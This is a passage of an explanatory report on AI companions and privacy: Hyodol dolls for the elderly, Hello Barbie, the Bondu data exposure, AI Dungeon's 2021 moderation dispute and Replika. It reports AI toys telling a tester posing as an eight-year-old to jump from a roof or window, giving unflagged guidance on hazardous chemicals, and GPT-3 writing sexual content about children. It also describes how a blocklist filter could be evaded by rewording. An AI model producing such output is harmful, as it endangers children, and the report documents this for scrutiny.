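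Users who agree to meet a reporter are likely to be among the happiest, but researchers have studied less select groups. Cho Heesook's team at Gangwon National University's medical school followed 42 people aged 67 to 98 who used Hyodol for six months, looking for changes in depression and in how they managed daily life, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*. Without a comparison group of similar people who received no doll, a study like this can detect an improvement but can't show that the doll caused it, since new recipients may also get more attention from the officials who deliver the dolls.

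A fall in depression also wouldn't show whether the doll draws people away from company. Bang's comparison of the doll with her daughter could mean that the doll fills hours when nobody would have come anyway, or that she has less reason to telephone. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants and spent more time with others. A local government with more applicants than dolls could run a similar test by choosing recipients by lottery, then counting visits and calls for people with and without a doll.

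The doll's requests also make ordinary signs harder for a carer to interpret. If a carer finds crumbs around its mouth, the owner may have become confused about whether it eats, or she may be playing along with its repeated requests for a snack. Someone who knows her could probably tell which, but an automated report from the doll might not show the difference.

### Who sees the data, and who can agree to it

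Relatives, carers and local officials may learn things about a Hyodol user that she did not choose to tell them. The company could learn more, because the doll continuously collects what users say and how they behave, according to Korea Product Post, which raised this as a privacy concern. A doll that runs on ChatGPT presumably also sends some of the conversation to an outside AI service. Toys that store children's speech create a similar problem, but parents usually buy those, whereas the state often supplies Hyodol.

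Deccan Herald's *South Korea launches AI dolls to combat loneliness for senior citizen* describes Hyodol as a robot for older people with dementia who are lonely or isolated. Valid consent requires a person to understand what she is agreeing to and to be able to change her mind, and dementia undermines both. A woman may understand on the day of delivery that the doll sends reports to the district office, but forget by the following week. The more convincing the doll is, the more likely she is to believe it is a grandchild, and then she no longer knows that there is anything to consent to.

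A relative or guardian can sign for her, but they have their own interests in the decision. A daughter who lives far away gains peace of mind from the alerts, and an overworked care office can make fewer visits. They may still be right to accept the doll, because without it she could die and not be found for weeks. Emergency alerts are much easier to justify than storing everything she says. She would probably want help after a fall, whatever else she has forgotten, but she may not want officials to know what she tells the doll about her family.

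Local governments could act on this difference by asking for separate permission for alerts, mood reports and stored speech, and by keeping only the alerts when a user cannot decide for herself. Carers could explain the doll again at each visit and take it seriously if the user covers it up or puts it in a drawer. People who refuse the doll should keep their visits, because otherwise they have no real choice. Guests also need an explanation, since the doll may hear them.

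### Children who hit robots

Bang and Boutchia were gentle with their robots, but children are often rough with things that seem alive. For *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues gave 80 children aged about three to six an Aibo and a stuffed dog to play with, and filmed them while an interviewer asked questions. The children's answers were nearly the same for both toys. In about 63% of their answers to moral questions, such as whether it was all right to hit the dog, they granted Aibo moral standing, compared with 67% for the stuffed dog.

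The children treated the two dogs very differently, which a researcher who had only asked questions would have missed. They threw, thumped or roughly handled the stuffed dog 184 times and Aibo only 39 times, though they were about equally affectionate to both. They startled at Aibo or shrank from it 143 times, but did so only once with the stuffed dog, so some of their gentleness with Aibo may have been fear.

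Some children behave much worse in public, with no interviewer beside them. Dražen Brščić and colleagues at ATR, a Japanese research institute, had a robot move around a shopping mall and found that children persistently blocked its path. Some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015) describes a way for the robot to leave before the abuse happens. IEEE Spectrum covered the paper in *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*.

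The researchers first built a statistical model of when abuse occurred. With this model, the robot estimated the risk of abuse based on how long people had been interacting with it, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. Several short people with no tall one nearby were probably children without their parents. When the estimated risk rose too high, the robot moved towards a busier area or a taller person, so that an adult would be close enough to step in. The researchers developed the method in a pedestrian simulation and then tested it in the mall, where it reduced the abuse.

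The robot uses height as a crude form of age assurance, which means any method of establishing or estimating whether someone is a child. It will misjudge short adults and tall children, but the mistakes hardly matter because at worst the robot rolls away from someone who meant no harm. It has to detect people's positions and heights but doesn't have to identify them, and nobody has to report or ban a child.

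The method does not address why children abuse the robot. Kanda, Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had seriously abused a robot in a mall, including by physical contact, for *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016). They obtained usable interviews from 23 children aged five to nine. Most said they had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed what they were doing, and about half thought the robot could perceive the abuse. These answers deserve some caution, because children whom an adult has just caught hitting something may say whatever seems safest. If the answers are accurate, a robot that cries out or pleads might encourage the curious children.

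IEEE Spectrum suggests that people may learn empathy for other beings as they grow up, and that adults are reluctant to hurt robots that respond in a lifelike way. But vandals, apparently adults, wrecked HitchBOT, a Canadian robot that had travelled thousands of miles by asking strangers for lifts.

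## Talking toys: Hello Barbie and Bondu

Children have always talked to their dolls, but until recently nobody recorded what they said. In late 2015 Mattel released Hello Barbie, a doll that answered children over Wi-Fi and stored recordings of their voices. Ten years later the start-up Bondu was selling a stuffed toy that talked using an AI model and stored the conversations as text. Both companies let parents see or hear what their children had told the toy.

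### How Hello Barbie worked

Hello Barbie had a microphone hidden in its necklace that came on only while a child held down the belt buckle. As Vlahos (2015) explains in *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child*, the doll sent the recording to ToyTalk, the company that built the speech system with Mattel. ToyTalk's software turned the speech into text, searched it for keywords and picked a reply from about 8,000 lines that writers had scripted and an actress had recorded. The doll responded in less than a second.

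The writers planned each conversation as a branching tree. If the doll asked how a child was, "fine" or "fantastic" led to a cheerful answer and "bad" led to sympathy. They prepared for nearly 200 answers to a question about favourite music. When the software didn't recognise an answer, the doll used a line that would fit almost anything, such as "Really? No way!" ELIZA had also worked from keywords, but Hello Barbie could bring up a child's answers days or weeks later. Sarah Wulfeck, one of the writers, wanted the software to record whether a girl's grandmother had died, so that the doll wouldn't mention her.

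ToyTalk kept the recordings, partly to improve the scripts and partly because children's speech is harder for software to recognise than adults', according to The Register's *Hello Barbie*. Parents could get highlights by e-mail daily or weekly. They could use their account to play the clips, delete them, or share them on Facebook, Twitter or YouTube. *Hello Barbie, hello hackers* (Taylor and Michael, 2015) pointed out that ToyTalk's privacy terms also allowed it to give recordings to contractors and disclose them to comply with court orders.

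The main US children's privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects data online from a child under 13. ToyTalk asked for consent in an e-mail with a large orange button marked "I give permission". But parents can consent only for their own children, and the doll could record visiting playmates. Two mothers sued Mattel and ToyTalk in California over this, and wanted the companies to find a way to recognise when another child was speaking (ABA Journal's *Moms sue Mattel, saying 'Hello Barbie' doll violates privacy*). ToyTalk answered that kidSAFE, a certification programme, had approved the doll under COPPA. Sony later had the same problem in Illinois with Aibo and visitors' faces.

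### What the writers expected to hear

Wulfeck imagined a girl taking the doll into her bedroom and closing the door. She told Vlahos she had "no doubt" the girl would ask it intimate questions she wouldn't ask an adult. The writers therefore scripted careful replies. If a child asked whether the doll believed in God, it would say that beliefs were very personal. If she asked whether she was pretty, it would tell her she was, and that she was also smart, talented and funny. If she said other children were bullying her, it would suggest talking to a grown-up. It would ignore insults, because ToyTalk thought reacting would encourage more. Wulfeck's examples did not include a child saying that someone at home was hurting her.

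ToyTalk's chief executive, Oren Jacob, was more relaxed about what parents might hear. He told The Register that whatever a child said to the doll, "mummy and daddy will have heard it before". That is hard to reconcile with what his own writer, Wulfeck, expected. If Wulfeck was right, some parents would receive by e-mail what their daughter had decided not to tell them.

Before Hello Barbie's release, Mattel could watch children as well as listen to them. Once the doll was on sale, ToyTalk would have only the recordings. In August 2015, Mattel staff sat behind one-way glass while seven girls aged six to eight tried the doll in a mock playroom. One of them, Tiara, told the doll that her sister did nothing nice for her, and had helped with her project and then destroyed it. The doll replied, "Oh, yeah, tell me more!" and soon asked whether Tiara had told her sister how cool she was. Staff behind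 the glass could see Tiara gritting her teeth.

### Who should hear a child's secret

Before the doll went on sale, Amanda Zink posed a harder case in her essay *Hello Barbie*, in which an eight-year-old tells the doll that her father comes into her room at night and hurts her. If the doll advised her to talk to a grown-up, she might go back to him. Even if she told nobody else, he could hear what she said when the week's recordings arrived. Zink cites a figure that parents commit 80% of child abuse.

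A company that stores such recordings has a strong reason to look for them, since a frightened child may dare to tell no one but the doll. Zink cites an estimate that one American child in four suffers maltreatment at some point. At that rate, some of the children who use a popular talking toy will certainly have been abused, whether or not they mention it. An employee who heard a plea for help while checking the speech recognition could hardly ignore it. Zink suggests that software might flag certain words, chosen with child protection services, before the recordings reach the parents.

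But children pretend, test limits and don't have to tell a toy the truth. A search for words such as "hurt" would mostly find scraped knees and make-believe injuries. A false positive that led to an investigation could do lasting harm to an innocent family. Susan Linn, who ran the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, accused Mattel of "eavesdropping on a child's heart and soul" (KUNC's *Hello Barbie, what do you want to talk about today* (2015)). Searching for signs of abuse would mean more eavesdropping, though for a better reason.

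Screening might not protect the child either. A violent father who noticed that a recording was missing could guess why. He could also delete recordings himself. Zink asks whether a company should examine what parents delete, since an abuser has the most to hide. The company might catch some abusers this way, but it would break its promise to every parent who had deleted a recording.

ToyTalk's co-founder Martin Reddy defended parental access by saying that parents should be "in full control of their child's data" and that many enjoyed hearing the funny things their children said (Tom's Guide's *Is Mattel's Talking Barbie Safe For Your Kids?*). A better argument is that most parents don't abuse their children, and a parent might learn from the doll that a relative or babysitter was doing so. Adi Kamdar of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that children may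 talk about things they don't want their parents to hear. Taylor and Michael thought that children in any home need places to play without wondering which adult is listening.

ToyTalk could have avoided much of this by deleting each recording as soon as the doll had answered. A violent father or a hacker would then have had nothing to play back. ToyTalk would have lost material for improving its software, and nobody could have used the doll to detect abuse. But the user agreement, as Zink describes it, did not mention looking for abuse, so children took the risk of storage without any promise of that benefit. Even without storing recordings, ToyTalk could have improved the script by having the doll suggest a teacher or a helpline as well as "a grown-up".

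### What children thought the doll could do

Arguments about a child's privacy depend partly on what the child believes is happening. McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues (2017), at the University of Washington, studied these beliefs in *Toys that Listen*. In August 2016 they interviewed nine Seattle-area parents, each with a child aged six to ten. The children played with Hello Barbie and with CogniToys Dino, a toy dinosaur that used IBM's Watson software to answer open questions. They played first while their parent watched, then in another room with a researcher, who asked whether the toy could remember what they said, whether they would tell it a secret, and whether their parent could hear what they had told it. The researchers avoided asking for an actual secret.

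The researchers counted six of the nine children as not thinking that a parent could hear unless the parent was nearby. Their table of answers is a little less clear-cut, with four plain noes and one "probably not". The university's own summary (University of Washington, 2017) says that most of the children did not know the toys were recording them. The answers about memory suggest a narrower misunderstanding. Four children said the toy could remember what they told it, and a fifth thought it remembered some of it, but these children may not have known that other people could listen to what the toy remembered.

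One six-year-old boy said that the toy would remember, and that he would tell it a secret his mother could not hear. His mother then explained that everything he told the doll would end up on the computer, where they could talk about it, and when she asked whether that would be fun, he said, "That's pretty scary."

The parents were divided about listening to the recordings. One disliked the idea of logging in while her daughter was "just talking and having fun", and said she had no time to go through the clips. Another would have liked an alert when her child said something inappropriate. A third thought the recordings might help if she were worried about her daughter, but she would rather hear from the girl herself. None would have posted the clips on social media. Yet every parent clicked the orange button, and none commented on the e-mail. COPPA relies on that click to protect the child,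 but these parents gave it little thought, even with a researcher in the room.

Interviews with nine families from one city can't establish how common these beliefs are, and the questions themselves may have prompted the parents to think about privacy. But they do show that a child can misunderstand a listening toy in a way that matters. The researchers recommended that toys tell children when they are recording, perhaps by having Barbie say "I'll remember everything you say to me", and that companies delete recordings after a fixed time, such as a week. They also saw a conflict in what parents wanted. A toy that alerts parents to certain topics has to record and process what the child says, but many of the same parents did not want the company to do that.

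### Bondu's open console

Bondu markets its toy for children aged three to nine. The toy generates its replies with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, whereas Wulfeck wrote Barbie's in advance. Bondu gives the model the child's profile and earlier conversations to help the toy keep up a friendship, so the company has a reason to store them.

Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, writes in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (2026) that a neighbour who had ordered two Bondu toys asked him in January 2026 whether they were safe. After about half an hour looking at Bondu's systems, his friend Joel Margolis found a web console with a button marked "Login with Google". The console looked like a page for parents, but logging in opened the company's main administration panel. Thacker also got in with his own Google account. The login evidently checked who visitors were but not whether they were allowed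 in.

The console held more than 50,000 chat transcripts, nearly every conversation children had had with the toy. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) notes that only conversations parents or staff had deleted were missing. The console also held children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, the names of their relatives, the name each child had given the toy, and the goals parents had set for their child. Thacker and Margolis could also see each toy's approximate location, restart it and change its software. A separate flaw let them retrieve any child's profile by guessing an identification number.

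Bondu had taken some precautions. It deleted audio automatically after a set period, and nobody could use the console to listen through a toy's microphone. But the text it kept contained the same private information and was easier to search than audio.

Margolis e-mailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 p.m. on Saturday 10 January and wrote to its chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later. He sent the full report at 6:44, and Bondu took the console offline ten minutes later. Its engineers fixed the flaws by the next day and found a few more. The company said it found no visitors in its access logs except the two researchers. Thacker praised the response, but the children were lucky that researchers found the console first. Bondu had ample warning that such data could leak. In November 2015, as Hello Barbie was reaching the shops, the toy maker VTech had reported a breach that affected 6.3 million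 children's accounts and included photographs, audio files and chat logs.

After the console was closed to strangers, Bondu still had to settle who inside the company should see the transcripts. Thacker wrote that the whole team shared customer support work, "so they all had access". Senator Maggie Hassan quoted him in a letter to the company on 3 February, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published. She contrasted his remark with the promise on Bondu's website that access was "strictly limited to authorized core team members" who needed it. Both statements could be true if everyone on the team did support work, but the limit would then not have excluded anyone on the team.

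Hassan asked how many employees could see the data, how long Bondu kept transcripts, and how it had concluded that there were no other intruders. She also took up the problem Zink had raised in 2015, asking whether Bondu monitored conversations for signs of abuse, how many reports about users it had made to the police or other outside bodies, and whether it checked data for evidence of a crime before a parent deleted it. She gave the company until 23 February to reply.

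Her questions raise conflicting demands, because a company that looks for abuse needs people who can read what children said. Those people don't have to be the staff who answer routine product questions. Children would be exposed far less if a few trained reviewers could open only flagged conversations, and the company logged each one they opened, than if the whole team had access through a console.

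### What testers found and parents had not noticed

Bondu said it had tested the toy for 18 months with thousands of families, under "continuous monitoring", and had not received "a single report of unsafe or inappropriate behavior". The claim about reports covers only what parents noticed and reported.

Common Sense Media tested AI toys itself instead of waiting for reports of problems. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published in January, its researchers talked to Bondu, Grem and Miko 3 using accounts that gave the child's age as between 6 and 13. Some conversations were planned and others were free play. The group judged 27% of the toys' responses inappropriate for children. When a researcher posing as an eight-year-old said she liked jumping off her bunk and asked where else she could jump from, Miko 3 suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window".

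In the same month the group published a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate. It concluded that the true rate was much higher, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 27% is a share of responses and the 4% is a share of parents. The testers were also adults who raised difficult subjects on purpose, so 27% is not an estimate of what a child hears in ordinary play. Parents do seem to miss a lot, though, since a third of those polled were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate.

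The tests also showed gaps in parental monitoring. When a tester posing as an eight-year-old made a series of statements about self-harm, Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for the parent. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals without flagging it, so a parent who relied on the alerts could have missed the more dangerous conversation. Across the toys, supposedly "real time" alerts arrived late, and some transcripts omitted words without explanation.

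Testers who said they were hurt or scared got inconsistent answers. Some toys suggested talking to a trusted adult, some treated the statement as a game, and others refused to discuss it. Toys that use AI models can converse far more flexibly than Barbie could with its 8,000 lines, but they have not solved the problem of how to respond to a child who is in danger from her father. If Bondu flagged her words as it flagged the statements about self-harm, the alert would go to a parent, possibly her father.

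### California's ban

Consumer and children's groups had warned parents against AI toys before Christmas 2025. One of them, the Public Interest Research Group, reported that some of the toys would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth (OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025)). In California, Senator Steve Padilla's office cited Common Sense Media's findings in support of his bill to halt sales. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026.

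Until 1 January 2031, the law forbids anyone to make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. A toy is any physical product designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16. Common Sense Media found cuddly toys labelled 13+ whose advertisements featured children as young as three. Because the ban covers toys for children under 16, a maker can't avoid it by labelling a toy 13+.

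Padilla presented the ban as a pause for lawmakers to write safety standards. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, had objected in March that it was too broad and would "deny children access to potentially beneficial technologies" (*California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, 2026). The law is blunt in that it makes no exception for a toy that processes speech on the device and stores nothing, although such a toy would avoid most of what went wrong at Bondu. But local processing would not have stopped Miko 3 from recommending the roof, and no toy maker has yet shown that it can reliably prevent such answers.

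The ban does not cover the chatbots that teenagers use on their phones. Families who already own a Bondu may keep using it, and the new law does not require the company to delete the transcripts it holds.

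## AI Dungeon: reading players' private stories, 2021

Latitude, a start-up in Utah, sold AI Dungeon as a text adventure game, not as a companion, but in 2021 the game led to the best-documented early dispute over whether a company may read people's private roleplay with an AI. Latitude's staff read players' stories on purpose, to look for sexual content involving children, unlike Bondu, which exposed children's conversations by mistake.

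Nick Walton, a computer science student, built the first version of AI Dungeon in spring 2019. He had started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers and wanted a computer to act as dungeon master, the person who decides the results of players' actions. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, his first version offered players a list of actions, but the version that became popular let them type anything. If a player typed "see if I can fly", the game sent those words and some of the preceding story to a language model, software that predicts what text is likely to come next. The prediction became the next part of the story. Players could edit it, undo it or ask for another.

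In mid-2020 Latitude began offering subscribers GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI sold access to over the internet. Stories played with GPT-3 passed through both companies' systems. Walton said in *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (Publishers Weekly, 2020) that players noticed the improvement at once and offered to pay for it.

### Why players wrote erotica

The freedom that made AI Dungeon a good fantasy game also made it good for erotica. Its model was trained on billions of words of web text, some of it pornographic. Players could set up any scene, delete anything they didn't like and keep the result private. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI required most of its customers to filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude, the game's developer.

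Some players had reasons beyond arousal. A married man interviewed for Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* used the game to explore sadomasochistic fantasies his wife did not share, because he could not imagine being unfaithful to her. A survivor of child sexual abuse who posts as CabbieCat found it therapeutic to build a scene the player could pause or change at will.

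Walton told Utah Business that the pornography was "not something we expected," but within days of the game's release in December 2019, players sent him examples that had made them uncomfortable, and he acknowledged the problem on Reddit. Some complained that the game brought up sex unprompted, for instance when they tried to mount a dragon. In the early months, players also reported online that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. These complaints predate the arrival of GPT-3, which is when Techdirt says the content problems began.

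Latitude responded with an optional "safe mode" that blocked AI suggestions containing certain words. Players noticed that for a time the company also tested a filter that changed "rape" to "respect". When staff learned that a player had generated sexual content about children, they banned the player. But in February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that the company did not intend to police what happened in players' stories. By then Latitude knew from complaints and forum posts what some people were doing, but not how many.

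### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how they came to act. OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that made the game generate sexual stories involving children. In *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, Latitude said it had noticed such stories among those that players published earlier in the year, and had itself approached OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI could check the text that reached its model whether or not the player published the story.

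OpenAI then banned such content. By Latitude's account, OpenAI gave it the choice of building its own filter in a very short time or adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked topics such as sex between adults and fantasy violence. Latitude agreed with the ban. It also thought there was a real risk that OpenAI would shut it down, so it hurriedly built a filter.

On 26 April Latitude switched the filter on as a test, without telling players. Some began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and worked out that it appeared in stories involving minors or bestiality. The next day Latitude explained in a blog post that it was looking for sexual content involving minors, and that it would review flagged content to improve the system, enforce its rules and comply with the law. It later told players on Discord that a moderator who thought a flag was mistaken would stop reading, but one who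 thought it was correct might look through the player's other stories.

Many flags were mistaken. Players found that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop". One player posted a screenshot in which the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after the word "fuck". The same player told Vice about another story, in which the filter stopped a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of passages that the filter should have caught but missed. Techdirt describes the filter as a blocklist, a list of forbidden words, which would explain both kinds of error, because such a list can't distinguish a laptop's age from a person's and misses anything a player phrases differently.

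Players were furious. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6, and the volunteers who moderated a Discord server for players effectively closed it so that they could sleep. Many players accepted a ban on sexual content about children but feared that Latitude would gradually forbid more, or objected to strangers reading their stories. CabbieCat compared the discovery to learning that there had been "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along". Walton said that staff looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the rules, but a moderator had to open a flagged story to find out whether it broke them.

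Some players looked for another game. A reporter for Utah Business watched the Discord server of NovelAI, a new competitor, grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before NovelAI had a product to try. NovelAI used an open-source model that OpenAI did not control. If the players who wrote about children moved there too, OpenAI and Latitude had not stopped them from writing such stories and could no longer see them.

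### What the exposed stories showed

The same week, players learned that outsiders could also have read their stories. On 18 April a security researcher known as AetherDevSecOps had found a flaw that let anyone download unpublished stories in bulk. The researcher had reported the same flaw before, and Latitude had fixed it, but it had come back. The researcher told Latitude again and published a report after the company had fixed it. Symmetrical Data Security's *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) reproduces that report. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude admits that it took too long to tell players and says that, to its knowledge, nobody else used the flaw to take data.

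AetherDevSecOps had downloaded all 343,000 adventures that players created over four days in April. The researcher excluded multiplayer games, copies of adventures and all text written by the AI, and kept no more than five adventures per player. A program then searched the remaining 188,000 adventures for sexual words. In 31.4% of them, the player had typed at least one word that the researcher considered exclusively sexual. The share rose to 46.3% when the count included words that can also have an innocent meaning.

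These percentages could be too low or too high. The researcher called them lower bounds because the word list was incomplete, but a single crude joke was enough to count a long adventure about dragons as explicit. The data don't support Vice's report that roughly half of the game's content was porn. They also don't support the researcher's remark that almost half of the players were involved, because the percentages count adventures, not people. Erotica was still clearly a common use of the game, and players wrote some of it themselves, since the researcher had counted only what they typed.

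Latitude declined to tell Wired how many adventures contained sexual content. It could have counted them with software, without anyone reading a story, as the researcher AetherDevSecOps did. AetherDevSecOps published only phrases that occurred in at least ten adventures and reported deleting the rest. This was close to aggregate analysis, although it began with an unauthorised download of people's private stories.

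The report didn't estimate how many stories were about children, so the base rate of the content Latitude was looking for is unknown. According to the report, players were starting about 86,000 adventures a day. If the filter had wrongly flagged only 1% of them, moderators at the company, which had 20 employees, would have had to open about 860 harmless stories every day.

### Bans for text the AI wrote

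Latitude later admitted that its first filters had banned players automatically, that some of these bans were wrong, and that some players had lost their accounts over text they had not written. Players had found unsafe material in the stories Latitude used to fine-tune its model, that is, to train it further on the kind of writing the company wanted. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model. It then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also been trained on unsafe text, which Latitude could not remove, so the AI kept putting forbidden content into players' stories.

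So a stored story is poor evidence of what its player wanted, unless the operator checks who wrote each line. AetherDevSecOps had separated the players' words from the AI's in the downloaded data, so Latitude could presumably have done the same before it banned anyone. That would not have settled every case, because a player might have left in one of the AI's sentences by mistake or typed something innocent that the AI then made sexual.

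In August 2021 Latitude stopped enforcing its rules by reading private stories, and said it agreed with players that the practice had invaded their privacy. That month it also reached a new arrangement with OpenAI. If a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it, Techdirt reports. OpenAI could keep text it objected to away from GPT-3, and players could continue stories that broke OpenAI's rules but not Latitude's, though on slower models.

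### OpenAI's part in the dispute

When the dispute began, Latitude bought all its language models from OpenAI, so it had little power to refuse OpenAI's terms. It has said it had to review stories by hand to comply. If so, the players blamed Latitude for a decision it had not made freely. But Latitude had chosen to depend on a single supplier, and nothing in its account suggests that OpenAI told it to start the test without warning players.

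Some of the stories also leaked through OpenAI's data labelling. On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 extracts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, they were posted by a contractor for Taskup, which worked for a firm that labelled data for OpenAI. The contractor's job was to mark texts that contained sexual content involving children, to help OpenAI identify such material. Latitude says it did not know that OpenAI had shared the stories and had not given permission.

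The contractor claimed to have information that could identify a player. Latitude thought the player might have typed real names and places into a story. It delayed telling its players, partly on legal advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve its announcements. OpenAI told Latitude it had stopped sending samples to the labelling firm.

Even with a classifier, people usually have to read and label examples before it can learn from them. In this case, the players had never heard of the people who did the reading.

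OpenAI had a good reason to step in, because its model was generating sexual stories about children. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one", and added, "This is not the future for AI that any of us want." If OpenAI had left the matter to Latitude, it would have been relying on a company whose players had complained about such scenes for more than a year.

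OpenAI's earlier conduct is harder to defend. It had promised to vet its customers carefully, yet it exempted Latitude from its filters and used AI Dungeon in its marketing as an example of what its technology could do. In 2019 it had delayed releasing the full version of GPT-3's predecessor, citing fears of misleading news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI later wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most". It could have learned about the form misuse took in AI Dungeon by reading the game's forums before supplying the game with GPT-3.

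Latitude later changed its main supplier and rebuilt the game so that it no longer depends on only one.

### Limiting the AI instead of punishing the player

Latitude now uses what it calls the "Walls Approach", which restricts what the AI may write in a private story. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* states that the AI must not produce content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The game generates several possible replies each time the player types something. If one fails the filter, the player gets another, and if none passes, a message explains what happened and suggests ways to continue. The player's account is not at risk, and nobody reads the story.

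For other content, players choose how much sex and violence the AI may write. Those who want the most permissive setting have to confirm that they are 18, according to Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?*. This is a very weak form of age assurance. An outside company, Hive, scores the AI's replies against the chosen setting. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* assures players that Hive deletes the text immediately afterwards.

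Published work is treated more strictly. It has to follow community guidelines, and software gives each scenario an age rating before publication. Authors who disagree with the rating can ask a human to review it.

The main advantage of restricting the AI is that mistakes do little harm. If a player mentions a laptop and wrongly triggers the filter, they may get a different reply, but they won't lose their account or have a stranger read their story. Latitude also doesn't need to work out whether the player or the AI introduced a forbidden theme, because the filter applies to the next reply either way.

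The disadvantage is that a determined player can keep rewording a request, at no risk, until the filter makes a mistake. Bans would deter some of these players. Whether that justifies reading private stories depends largely on what one thinks the harm is. A filter on the AI's replies directly, though imperfectly, addresses the harm of an AI producing such text. But it does nothing about the fear that the person typing may abuse a child, and it doesn't alert the company to him.

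Techdirt's case study, written with the non-profit Trust & Safety Foundation, raises several questions for companies in Latitude's position. They include how to moderate a tool that keeps generating new text, how to prepare for expected and unexpected abuse, and how effective a blocklist can be when the possible text is infinite. AI Dungeon's first filter suggests that a blocklist is not very effective in that case. The hardest question is how a company should apply its standards to content that stays private. Latitude enforces one prohibition in private and many more in public, which makes sense because other players, some of them children, may come across a published story.

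### What Latitude can no longer detect

Latitude promises slightly more privacy than its technology can guarantee. Latitude's *What’s the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* tells players that the company encrypts private stories and that its staff "cannot see them". But the game has to decrypt parts of a story to send them to the AI, so an employee with enough access could presumably read them. Encryption mainly protects players from a thief who copies the stored files, and players have to rely on the company's policy to keep curious staff from reading their stories.

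The policy has a few exceptions. According to Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, staff read what players type only with permission, when a player needs support or sends feedback to improve the AI. A player who thinks the filter for sexual content involving minors has made a mistake can also press a button to continue, which sends the story for review without the player's name. The story may still contain names the player typed, as the one in the Taskup leak may have.

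If Latitude keeps to this policy, it will not notice a player who uses private stories to plan an attack, or one who types that he wants to die. If a child falsely confirmed that she was 18 and wrote about a relative who was abusing her, no one at the company would know. Latitude also cannot tell a survivor such as CabbieCat from someone rehearsing abuse. The human review of 2021 would have found few of these people either, because reviewers looked only for sexual content involving minors. An operator legally required to detect such dangers could not copy this policy unchanged.

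Latitude could still count how often its filter blocks a reply, without recording whose story it was. It would then know whether attempts to produce forbidden content were becoming more common, but it could not act against a particular player.

This loss may be acceptable in a game where people mostly write fiction, and Latitude applies the same approach to private worlds in Voyage, its newer game platform. It is harder to accept in a product that people confide in as themselves. The married man who spoke to Vice had used one such product, the chatbot Replika, before AI Dungeon. He valued being able to threaten it without anyone judging him, and an operator that read only the threats would have had trouble interpreting his behavior.

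## Replika: romance, its removal and its users' grief

Luka, a company in San Francisco, launched Replika in 2017 as a chatbot friend to confide in. Users choose its name, gender and appearance, and exchange messages with it on a screen that shows it as an animated figure. They mostly talk to it as themselves, not as characters in a fantasy. Many came to treat it as a lover or spouse, and Luka charged them to do so. In February 2023, without warning users, the company stopped Replika from having sexual conversations.

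The idea for Replika came from a memorial chatbot. Roman Mazurenko, a friend of Luka's founder Eugenia Kuyda, died in November 2015 after a car hit him in Moscow. In 2016 Kuyda used their text messages to train a chatbot to imitate his writing, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Replika followed about a year later. Kuyda told Vice in 2023 that its purpose had always been platonic companionship and helping people examine their own thoughts.

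### How Luka sold romance

Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, started using Replika when he was lonely during the pandemic. Tong's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* describes how Butterworth and his Replika, Lily Rose, went from friendship to romance and then to erotic roleplay, in which user and chatbot act out sexual scenes in text. Eventually they "married" in the app. Butterworth's human wife allowed the relationship because she didn't take it seriously.

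Luka had designed the app to make such a marriage possible. For about $70 a year, subscribers could choose whether Replika was their friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) quotes Luka's description of the spouse option, which invited subscribers to "Exchange vows and roleplay married life", and estimates that roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika. In March 2023 Luka said it had 2 million users, 250,000 of whom paid.

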